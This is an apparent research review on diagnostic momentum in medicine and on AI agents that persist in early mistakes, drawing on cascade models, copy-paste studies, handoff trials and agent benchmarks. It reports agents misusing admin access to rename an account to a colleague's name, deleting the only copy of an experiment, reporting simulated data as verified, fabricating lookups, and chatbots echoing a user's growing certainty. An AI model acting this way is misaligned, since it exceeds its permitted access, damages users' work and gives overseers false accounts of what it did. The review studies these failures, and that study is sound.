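Some evidence also suggests that people avoid double counting. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment on how information spreads through conversation, found that its data best fitted a model in which people keep track of where a claim came from.

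Medical records often make it hard to tell whether a repeated diagnosis rests on new evidence. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) discusses a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", so the physician suspected a pulmonary embolism and ordered a scan. The patient said he had never had an embolism. The physician searched nearly a decade of notes and found that "PE" had originally meant "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted it into the medical history by mistake, and others had carried it forward. Kearney-Strouse quotes another doctor who found the same mistake in a different patient's problem list.

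The case shows why the number of entries is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. The emergency department added a correction, but Hirschtick worries that a later doctor will see many entries for the embolism and only one against it. The case doesn't show that repetition made the physician more suspicious, since one entry might have been enough.

Doctors can repeat a label without checking it, though some surely do check. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 56-year-old man whose record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. Anyone who had read that entry with the patient in mind would have questioned it.

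### Information cascades

People can also keep repeating a wrong answer while reasoning correctly. Economists call this an informational cascade. It begins when a person's best choice is to copy the people before them, whatever their own information suggests.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people who choose one after another between two options. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not why. In medical terms:

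1. The first doctor follows her own signal and chooses A.
2. The second doctor also chooses A if his signal agrees. If it favours B, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both chose A, the third doctor should choose A even if her own signal favours B. The first doctor's signal cancels hers, and the second doctor's choice more likely reflects a signal for A than a coin toss.
4. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have chosen A either way. He learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was and also chooses A. So does everyone after him.

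If each signal is right 60% of the time, it is as strong as the 1.5-to-1 findings in the earlier calculation. Two choices of A justify 63% confidence in A. A third doctor whose signal favors B should still be 53% confident in A, so she chooses A too. Even if a hundred more doctors choose A, the confidence their choices justify stays at 63%.

In this model, a long chain settles on the right answer with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the chance that each doctor's own signal is right. When p is 60%, the chain ends up wrong 37% of the time, compared with 40% for one doctor deciding alone. If the doctors had shared their signals, a long enough chain would almost always have got it right.

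*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and everyone initially thinks A is very slightly more likely to be better than B. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she goes with the initial preference for A, and everyone else follows. If she had followed her own signal instead, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Likewise, if a doctor writes down a contrary finding, it can help her colleagues even if it isn't strong enough to change her own decision.

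A cascade explains why a wrong diagnosis might persist, but not why confidence in it grows. Rational doctors in a cascade know that most of the agreement is copying, so their confidence stays at 63%. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational herds can't often be wrong if their members are very confident. Someone who assumes every follower judged independently becomes nearly certain. The referral-letter experiment looks more like rational following, since the suggestions barely changed the interns' confidence.

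A cascade is easy to break because it is based on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one new piece of public information can break it, even if that information is slightly weaker than a single person's signal. They suggest tonsillectomy as a possible medical cascade. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomy and others had three times that rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation. This example illustrates the model but does not test it.

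A pure cascade is also less likely on a ward than in a row of restaurants, because doctors can usually read the findings as well as the diagnosis and can examine the patient themselves. The model fits best when the next doctor gets only a problem list and has little time to look further.

### How records lose the word "possible"

A diagnosis can also come to seem more certain because someone leaves out a word. If one doctor writes "possible pneumonia" and the next writes "pneumonia", a third who reads only the second note can't tell that the first doctor was unsure.

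Often the first record of a diagnosis expresses no doubt, so later records have none to drop. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined 850 admission forms from a London hospital. Of the 420 forms that gave a single working diagnosis, 309 (74%) expressed no uncertainty, whereas 80% of the 430 forms with several diagnoses expressed some.

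The 74% overstates the problem a little, because 83 of the single entries were symptoms or laboratory results, such as chest pain, which don't need a "probably". Even if all 83 lacked a qualifier, so did about two-thirds of the entries that named a specific condition. Some of these cases must have been straightforward, but none of the 420 entries was marked as definite or confirmed, so a reader can't tell whether the doctor was sure of a diagnosis or just left out the qualifier. The study also captured only one moment, so it can't show how often doubt disappears from one note to the next.

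Copying does more to make old statements look current than to make them sound certain, because someone who copies "possible pneumonia" also copies "possible". Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied 60,127 notes from an American intensive care unit. The copied share of residents' text rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

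They also checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against test results, orders and other records. In 46% of the notes, some of the copied text came from another author, and 86% of the notes had at least one error in copied text. Most of the errors were omissions, and none was necessarily a misdiagnosis. About a ninth of the errors were statements that were no longer true, which were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text.

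Readers can mistake an old plan for a fact even when its wording hasn't changed. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who entered hospital after chemotherapy and had once had a pulmonary embolism. According to American Medical News (2013), an intern noted that she would receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots. Doctors copied the note for four days, and a resident and an attending physician signed it, apparently believing that she was getting the drug. She never received it, and two days after going home she returned to hospital with a pulmonary embolism.

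Coding rules can remove the doubt from a diagnosis when hospitals translate it into a standard code for billing and statistics. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) requires American coders to treat an inpatient's "probable", "suspected" or even "still to be ruled out" diagnosis at discharge "as if it existed or was established". If the doctor couldn't decide between two diseases and wrote "either/or", the coder records both as though they were confirmed. For outpatients, the coder must instead leave out the uncertain diagnosis and record something firmer, such as the patient's symptoms.

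British coders work with a different set of words. Chen and colleagues note that these coders can accept "probable" but not "likely" or "query", although doctors may mean the same thing by all three.

The patient with the weak leg had a discharge diagnosis of "suspected plexopathy", which an American coder would record as plexopathy under these rules. The specialists wrote "Query" before the explanation they actually favoured, so a British coder couldn't code it. The American rule exists because doctors investigate and treat a suspected disease much as they would an established one. It contributes to momentum only if a later clinician takes the code for a confirmed diagnosis, and the guidelines don't indicate how often that happens.

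### Tests that nobody orders

A wrong diagnosis can persist because nobody looks for the evidence against it. In the triage study, physicians who saw the heart-failure label tested for a clot about a third less often. A later reader who finds no sign of a clot in the chart may be reassured, although that means little if nobody tested for one.

Double counting makes this worse because the unjustified confidence it creates can stop a clinician from ordering the test most likely to correct it. Suppose doctors test for disease B whenever they think its probability is above 20%. The first clinician in the earlier calculation puts B at 40% and would order the test if it were available. The fourth puts it at 16% and wouldn't, although the findings are the same and the true figure is still 40%.

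Doctors' conversations with patients suggest that doubt often prompts a test. For *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter*, Khazen, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) recorded 28 urgent-care visits with seven doctors. The doctors often ordered tests when they were unsure, such as an X-ray for a foot that might have been broken or strained. In other cases they explained why a test wasn't worth doing.

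In 10 of the 28 visits, a doctor who began with an uncertain diagnosis later sounded more certain. Some may have learned something from examining the patient in between. One doctor, while examining a swollen eyelid, said "I think you have a blockage of one of the glands". When the patient later asked whether it was conjunctivitis or a stye, the doctor replied, "It's a stye." The patient may have wanted a clear answer. The measure is also rough, because Khazen and colleagues counted "probably" as certainty and "I think" as doubt.

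Stopping the search for information can also be rational. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if people have to give something up to get information, they will gather it only until a cascade starts and then imitate others. For a doctor, another test might mean an hour's delay, a dose of radiation for the patient or an argument with the radiology department.

### What depends on psychology and rank

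Most of this doesn't require human weaknesses, because any reasoner can count the same evidence twice if it receives claims without their sources. Human psychology adds to the problem. Yousif and colleagues found that people give repetition extra weight even when they know it comes from one source. An AI agent might not share this habit, but it can't trace a source that a summary left out.

Cascades are at least as general, because models of them assume that everyone is rational. Doubt can disappear whenever someone shortens a text, and it also disappears when agents pass information to each other. Any reasoner that must spend time or money on tests and chooses them according to its current belief can fail to run the one that matters. Doctors' forms and billing rules, however, are particular to hospitals.

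Hospital rank leads people to defer in two ways, and one of them, the belief that a senior colleague is more accurate, doesn't need a hierarchy. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else should follow, even if that person is only slightly better informed. Everyone from the third person onward would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then use her own judgement and reveal something new. One AI agent could also believe that another is more accurate, and defer to it for the same reason.

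Deferring to a superior out of fear differs from following a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect conformity enforced by penalties to be rigid, whereas a cascade breaks easily. In the heart-failure case, rank may well have played a part when the attending physician dismissed the junior residents' idea, but new evidence overturned the label a day later.

Mistakes can also pass from junior to senior staff. A doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* describes senior colleagues who rely on junior doctors to document the ward round and miss much of the detail. In the heparin case, the intern wrote the line and the attending physician signed it.

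## Do AI agents hold on to early mistakes within a single run?

AI agents often fail to recover from a mistake, and they often don't act on evidence that they were wrong. An agent may hold a belief too firmly, like a doctor who can't let go of a diagnosis, but it may also never notice the error, or have done damage that it can't undo. Most researchers have counted runs that went wrong and stayed wrong, without separating these causes.

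### Waiting for Alex Turner

All three problems appear in a run that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of searching the directory for Alex, it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

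The agent's belief that it had asked Alex was wrong from the start. According to Wang and colleagues, two of the outputs it received contained evidence of the error, and the long silence was another reason to check. The belief persisted, but they report no sign that the agent became surer of it while waiting, so this is not quite diagnostic momentum.

The agent also never noticed that anything had gone wrong. It could have fixed one mistake at any turn by writing to the right person. Renaming the account was harder to fix because it changed a system that other people used. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have left the new name in place, although the agent could have changed it back.

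### After the first mistake

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues published the largest study of how agents behave after a mistake. They analysed 2,518 trajectories, of which 1,851 were computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. They turned 1,423 of these into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the benchmark's software and computer-use runs.

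Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision, rather than just reading something, and was wrong on the evidence available at the time. It also had to lead the task away from any route to a solution, though a later step could still make up for it. The annotators agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). For at least the biology runs, they could see a language model's suggestions while they worked, which may have helped them agree.

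People marked a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and language models judged whether the agent noticed it and whether it carried on without correcting it. The agent recovered in 30.5% of these runs, meaning that it still solved the task. In 38.5%, its later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. In 72.6%, it took new actions or declared the task finished without correcting the mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and detection as "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the rest.

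In most runs, the agent noticed its mistake at some point, but usually only after an error message. It spotted the mistake with nothing visibly broken in only about one run in seven. Surprisingly, within both software work and computer use, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at most two percentage points more often than agents that didn't. Recovery rates differed much more between kinds of task.

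Rahman and colleagues use the term "failure signature" for runs in which an agent doesn't notice its mistake, carries on and doesn't recover. Only 13.7% of the runs showed all three, compared with about 19% expected if the three were independent. This is probably because agents overlooked their mistakes mainly in software work, where a failing test often led them to a fix anyway.

The 30.5% recovery rate covers only serious mistakes, since slips that left a route to the solution open weren't counted. Agents presumably recover from small mistakes more often. In 588 of the failed runs, about 43%, the annotators found no single first mistake because the runs seemed to go wrong gradually. When there was a first mistake, it wasn't always early. In TRAVERSE's failed computer-use runs, its median position was step 7 and the median run length was 24 steps, but in software work it was step 14 out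 of 23. The software and computer-use runs all came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may recover more often.

None of this shows how sure the agents were. Rahman and colleagues' list of failure types includes one for certainty where doubt was clearly due, but the two language models that sorted 6,967 mistakes never used it. The agents may still have been overconfident, because each mistake received only one label, and an agent that was too sure of something false would probably have been labeled under "false assumption". The two models also often disagreed about the exact type of mistake.

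They agreed better on broad categories of mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Agents tended to misjudge the situation first and issue bad commands afterwards, which fits the idea of a working hypothesis that later steps build on.

An agent can do permanent harm and still finish the task, so a recovery rate based on the final result does not measure this harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent completed the project, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs and judged 75% of them irreversible, although a second model produced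 a different count.

### Sticky errors and hard tasks

Rahman and colleagues also measured how mistakes cluster. Their "stickiness ratio" is the chance that a step is wrong right after a wrong step, divided by the chance that a step is wrong right after a correct one. A ratio of 1 would mean that a mistake is equally likely in both cases.

| Runs | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Stickiness ratio |
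|---|---|---|---|
| Software work | 3.0% | 40.4% | about 14 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | about 11 |
| Invented example with no carry-over | 3.5% | 33% | about 9 |

Hard tasks could produce much of the effect in these ratios, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem that one mistake leads to another. In the invented example, the agent gets 40% of its steps wrong in one run in ten, where the task is hard, and 1% wrong in the other nine. All the runs are equally long, and a mistake never affects the next step. The ratio is still about 9, because a wrong step probably belongs to a hard run, and so does the step after it.

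The length of a run creates a similar problem. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, distinguish the number of actions an agent takes from the number a task needs. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on one website, for example, needs eight. An agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part is still doing a short task. But the stickiness ratio pools the steps of all runs, so that agent counts for more than one with a short run. An agent that gets stuck and tries the same useless command 30 times in a row contributes 29 cases of a wrong step following a wrong step, even though it is only one agent on one task.

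Difficulty probably can't explain everything. An agent that gets 40% of its steps wrong throughout a hard run should make its first mistake within two or three steps on average. In half of the failed software runs in TRAVERSE, the agent took at least 14 correct steps before its first mistake. The models that sorted the mistakes also classified 58% of those in the first third of a run as fresh errors, compared with 39% in the last third, and traced the rest to something earlier. But a task can start easy and end hard, and it may be easy for a model that reads the whole transcript to connect a late mistake to an early one.

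Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, offer a rough check. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, they used signs of trouble early in a run to predict later errors. The prediction was only modestly good, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Task difficulty predicted later errors about as well, and adding the early signs to it improved the prediction only a little. So at least in that setting, much of the link between early and late trouble may come from the task.

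The stickiness ratio also misses some of the behaviour that most resembles momentum. Annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so sensible work that builds on an earlier mistake can count as correct. For example, waiting for a reply can count as correct even if the agent asked the wrong person. In software work, the step after a wrong one was marked correct about 60% of the time. The final step was marked correct in roughly 84% of all failed software and computer-use runs, including those with no marked mistake.

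### Forcing the first step

An experimenter can test whether an early step causes a failure by choosing that step for the agent and leaving the task unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions whose answers lay in a large graph of linked facts. The agent starts at one entry and follows links until it reaches the answer, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace.

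The researchers compared three ways of choosing a link. The simplest agent always took the link that looked best at that moment. Another used beam search, keeping up to eight promising paths open at once. The third simulated two steps ahead before choosing. All three used the same language model and the same scores for how promising a link looked.

The group then searched each graph for first-step traps, which were links that scored well immediately but led to a region where the answer was much farther away or out of reach. All three methods performed equally well when the group forced agents to take a correct first link, and all three failed when it forced them to take a trap. The paper gives no success rates for these outcomes, but it describes a clear contrast, which the difficulty of the question can't explain because only the first step changed.

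The experiment can't show that the agents clung to a belief. If a trap puts the answer out of reach, even an agent that realises its mistake immediately will fail. The forced step is more like giving a patient the wrong drug than writing the wrong diagnosis in the notes. The paths were also short. Questions in one of the main collections need one or two links, and those in the other usually need two to four, so the first link is a large part of the task. A mistake at step 1 of 3 may therefore matter much more than one at step 6 of 57.

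When the agents chose for themselves, the method made a big difference. The simplest agent fell into a trap at the first step 56% of the time, and after its first error it reached the answer in only 5% of cases. The agent that looked two steps ahead fell into a trap 24% of the time and recovered in 22% of cases. Failure to recover is therefore not a fixed property of a language model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent that looked ahead also made its first error later, at step 2.8 on average instead of 1.6, and its errors may have been milder. The trap experiments used Llama 3.1 8B by default, a small model from 2024, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the methods.

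A better test of belief would keep every option available to the agent and change only what it had written. The restarts of the matplotlib run come closer, because the agent could still have opened the right file after it adopted the wrong idea. But this is one run, and in the coarser control the largest drop came much later.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

Clinging to a mistake means ignoring or explaining away evidence against it, and often there is no such evidence for a while. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks and recorded when each agent made the error that decided the outcome. Half of the runs contained this error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no successful correction. It took until about step 16 for half to show a visible sign that something was wrong.

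In many of these runs, the agent seems to have lost its chance to recover before anything looked wrong, so a more open-minded agent would have had nothing to respond to. But "lost its chance" means only that the agent didn't recover, which is true of every run here because they all failed. The study also doesn't independently confirm TRAVERSE, because it uses the same terminal benchmark and includes all five models used in TRAVERSE's software and computer-use runs.

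Wang, Wen and colleagues, who also describe the Alex Turner run, found a very different pattern in another kind of work. Their main sample, which excludes that run, consists of 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions together. They traced each failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run's length later. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as a lookup that the agent never performed.

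In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, the evidence had reached an agent and no agent acted on it:

- In 41 runs, no agent ever mentioned the evidence.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

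Agents acted on the contrary evidence in 7 runs. The 19 runs come closest to showing a belief held too firmly, although an agent may also carry on because it has no better idea or because its instructions tell it to produce an answer. The 41 runs look more like failures to notice the evidence. In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake, so the problem began with how it formed the belief.

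In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. The system usually responded by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents soon repeated the same loop in a slightly different form. This looks like an agent relying on a working hypothesis that it no longer has reason to trust.

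The zero partly results from the method, though, because Wang and colleagues recorded only faults that led to a failure, which excluded any mistake the agents had fully repaired. Such repairs did occur in their data. In 11 runs, they placed the fault later than human annotators had, and in most of these the agents had corrected the mistake that the humans marked. The 88% has the same limitation, because a sample of failed runs excludes any agent that reads a contradiction, changes its mind and solves the task. Croskerry and Campbell's count of biases in 30 misdiagnoses also has this weakness.

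A language model, Claude, did all of the annotation, and nobody checked how often human annotators would agree with it. Each instance of Claude read a whole failed run before filling in the record, so hindsight could bias its judgements. A passing remark in step 9 is much easier to recognise as a contradiction after seeing the wrong answer in step 40. Human labels from an earlier project provide a partial check on where the mistakes occurred. Claude placed the mistake within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the error. There is no comparable check on the most important judgement here, which is whether an agent had the evidence and ignored it.

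Some of the agents may not have had a fair chance to use the evidence. In about 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, a content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Those runs were also the most likely to contain unused evidence. We can't tell from this sample whether those agents would have corrected themselves if their runs had continued.

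There is also some evidence that agents don't hold on to their beliefs. Song and Cai tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house, by comparing the state of the house implied by each agent's log with its true state. The agents quickly abandoned wrong beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too, which is the opposite of momentum and would cause a different kind of failure. One reason may be that an agent in ALFWorld gets a description of its surroundings after every move, so opening a cupboard corrects any mistake about what is inside, whereas an agent fixing a bug can make many edits without discovering that its theory is wrong.

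### A user who grows more certain

Hardly any of this research compares confidence with evidence, as a test for momentum requires. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, although they studied chatbots in conversation rather than agents at work. They wrote 24 scenarios in which an adult wonders whether they have ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). The symptoms fitted ADHD in eight scenarios, there was too little information to tell in another eight, and a different explanation, such as lack of sleep, was more plausible in the other eight.

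Each scenario had two versions with the same opening message. In one scenario, the user began by reporting that they put off boring tasks. In the evidence version, later messages added clinical facts, such as that the user had no similar trouble in childhood and still functioned well. In the conviction version, the user reported a positive online screening test, then recognised themselves in online ADHD content, then became more certain, and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis. Two raters judged whether each reply expressed more certainty than the information supported, which the researchers call a diagnostic boundary failure.

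Across ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, such failures rose from 9.7% of replies at the first message to 38.2% at the fifth when the user grew more convinced. The rate had already reached 29.2% at the fourth message, so the final request doesn't explain the whole rise. When the clinical evidence grew instead, the rate rose only from 9.0% to 11.8%. When evidence for another explanation accumulated, the chatbots' typical reply went from treating ADHD as possible to treating it as unlikely.

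The chatbots' replies became more certain as the user did, but the experiments on doctors did not find a similar effect. Interns who read a colleague's suggested diagnosis were hardly more certain than those who read none. The situations differ, though, because the interns read a suggestion once in a letter, while the user in the chat kept returning to the same idea.

That repetition makes the cause harder to identify. By the fifth message, the conviction version mentioned ADHD about six times on average, compared with about once in the evidence version, and was more than 50% longer. Repeating the word may have pulled the replies towards the diagnosis, whatever the user's tone. A positive screening result is also evidence of ADHD, though weak. The researchers cite figures suggesting that only about 12% to 22% of people who screen positive in primary care have ADHD, and they allowed for this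 when deciding how much certainty was reasonable.

The results for the final message are also hard to reconcile. The raters counted 55 of the 144 replies (38.2%) as boundary failures and 48 as unsupported confirmations of ADHD. But a separate measure assessed how the chatbots handled the request for confirmation, and its percentages for the three chatbots imply that about 120 replies were appropriate. That leaves at most about 24 that could have confirmed the diagnosis without support. The 38.2% figure may therefore be too high, though the upward trend across the earlier messages doesn't depend on it.

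Qin and colleagues opened a new chat for every message and pasted in everything the user had said so far, but none of the chatbot's own replies. The chatbots couldn't see their earlier answers, so they became more certain because of what the user had written, much like a clinician who inherits a confident note. This matters for agents because most of the confident sentences in an agent's context window are its own, and the experiment can't show whether a model gives those the same weight.

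## What is lost at a handoff, and can a structured note preserve it?

A structured note helps people pass on what they know but might forget to mention, though not what they haven't worked out. The best-known medical formats have no item for other diagnoses that are still possible. In experiments with AI agents, letting the writer of a note read the original record preserved much more information than asking for a better-organised note.

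### What SBAR and I-PASS ask for

SBAR and I-PASS are formats that list what clinicians should cover at a handoff. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) applies both to an invented patient, a 65-year-old man whose urinary infection has probably caused sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Format | Item | What the clinician covers |
|---|---|---|
| SBAR | Situation | Suspected sepsis; blood pressure 96/60 after fluids |
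| SBAR | Background | Diabetes and kidney disease; three days of fever and painful urination |
| SBAR | Assessment | Probably sepsis from a urinary infection, with kidney injury; treatment so far; a blood test still pending |
| SBAR | Recommendation | Watch blood pressure and urine output; call intensive care if the pressure drops again |
| I-PASS | Illness severity | Stable, unstable or a "watcher"; first and latest vital signs |
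| I-PASS | Patient summary | Symptoms, findings, treatment, response and working diagnosis |
| I-PASS | Action list | Pending results, tests to repeat, medicines to review |
| I-PASS | Situation awareness and contingency planning | What could go wrong, and what should make the team call for help |
| I-PASS | Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points of the plan |

A sender could mention other possible diagnoses under "assessment" or "patient summary", but neither format requires it. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* lists the parts of the patient summary as a summary statement, the events before admission, the hospital course, the ongoing assessment and the plan. Kshatri's SBAR example covers all four items but names only one cause, the urinary infection. In the I-PASS example, the receiver repeats the diagnosis as "suspected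 septic shock", which is more serious than the "suspected sepsis" in the SBAR version. Kshatri probably didn't intend the difference, but a sender can catch this kind of change during a read-back.

The emergency resident in the heart-failure case could have filled in every I-PASS item and still passed on the diagnosis of heart failure. It might have helped to write in the contingency item that the team should look for another cause if the patient didn't improve.

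Kshatri wants handoffs to include more than the two formats require. One of the review's examples compares a bare instruction to admit a patient "under medicine for fever" with a fuller note. The fuller note describes a patient with fever and low blood pressure, possibly caused by a urinary infection or dengue. It lists the treatment given and the results still pending, and includes a request for the ward to recheck the patient's blood pressure, urine output and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) within an hour. This would give the ward doctors a second diagnosis to consider and a time to reassess the patient. Kshatri offers the two notes as illustrations, so they don't show that the fuller one leads to better diagnoses.

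At least one handoff format has an item for doubt. *Improving Communication in Intensive Care Unit to Ward Transitions* (Fukui, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes ICU-PAUSE, a note for patients leaving intensive care, in which the U of "ICU" stands for uncertainty about the working diagnosis. The planned evaluation in ten hospitals will measure how often doctors use the template and how often they report communication failures, but not whether more patients get the right diagnosis.

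### What the I-PASS trials measured

The best-known trial, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards in nine hospitals. Medical errors fell from 24.5 per 100 admissions before the I-PASS handoff program to 18.8 afterwards, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Residents included each key item more often and spent no longer on handoffs. They had also attended a workshop, practised in role play and received feedback from senior doctors, so the format may explain only part of the improvement.

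None of the main I-PASS trials checked patients' diagnoses against an independent answer, so none measured diagnostic accuracy. The 2014 trial came closest by counting incorrect, delayed and missed diagnoses among the errors. These fell by about a third, from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. That is encouraging, but research nurses found the errors by reading charts and collecting reports from staff, which, like the comparisons with discharge diagnoses, can miss a wrong diagnosis that every doctor on the ward accepts.

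The trial also had no control group. At three of the nine hospitals, error rates didn't change significantly even though the handoffs improved. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, a larger drop than a handoff programme seems likely to cause. The doctors who classified the errors didn't know which period each one came from, but the nurses who looked for them did.

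Other I-PASS studies provide less evidence about diagnosis. In the same group's earlier study at one hospital, only about 15 of 350 errors and adverse events (4.3%) concerned diagnostic tests, according to MDedge. Boston Children's Hospital reported a 38% fall in harmful errors after a version of I-PASS that involved families in morning rounds, but that figure covers harmful errors of every kind.

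The programme later spread to 32 hospitals and to adult patients. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, asked residents how many of their recent patients had been harmed by a bad handoff. Reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year, and those of major harm from 1.7 to 0.9. Observers found that the share of written handoffs that usually or always covered all five items rose from 10% to 74%.

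Residents who have just trained in a new method may expect it to work, which could affect what they report. Several of the researchers also held shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

Better notes don't always improve patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaesdic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine elements of the notes had improved 18 months after the intervention, but found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions. Hospitals may also struggle to keep using I-PASS, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* names as the format's most obvious limitation.

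### Eight players and a 300-character note

Researchers can rarely tell whether the writer of a poor hospital note left something out or never knew it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, November 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents puzzles with known answers.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no explanation of how they work. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first.

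Each attempt is called a life, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. The score is the number of marks the agent has earned, from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives, so only the rules carry over. A designer can state all the rules of a world in a note of 300 characters, or about 50 words. With the designer's note, the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it.

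The main comparison is between one agent that plays eight lives and remembers them all, and a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain starts with a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before it. After its life, it writes a new note based on the old one and what it has just seen. Liu compared the average scores for lives five to eight.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent with its memory intact. The strongest, gpt-6-astra, scored 2.21 with no information, 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 as a single agent. The single agent gained 2.36 marks from its history, and about 19% of that gain was lost when the history was passed on through notes. The other models lost between 26% and 48%. By its eighth life, a chain did about as well as a single agent after roughly four lives, or two and a half to three for two of the weaker models.

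The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. The agent changes after every life, the account of past lives has to fit into 300 characters, and each note after the first is partly a summary of a summary. Liu ran two more chains to separate these effects. The table gives the results for another strong model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| Set-up | What the player starts with | What the writer of the note can read | Average marks |
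|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life | 1.65 |
| Chain with notes written from the record | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Chain with the full record | The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its memory of every earlier life | No note | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect. A new agent that read the full record did as well as the original agent, so changing the agent caused no loss. Replacing the record with a 300-character note lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record lowered it by another 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, a weaker model that was also worse at summarising the full record.

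The percentages for these worlds are probably a little too high, because Liu chose the worlds with the largest losses. Where a chain had done badly partly by chance, new runs would tend to do better even without the record. When gpt-6.1-sol played all 56 worlds, notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%. The margin of error is wide (0.15 to 0.64 marks), but the record clearly helped.

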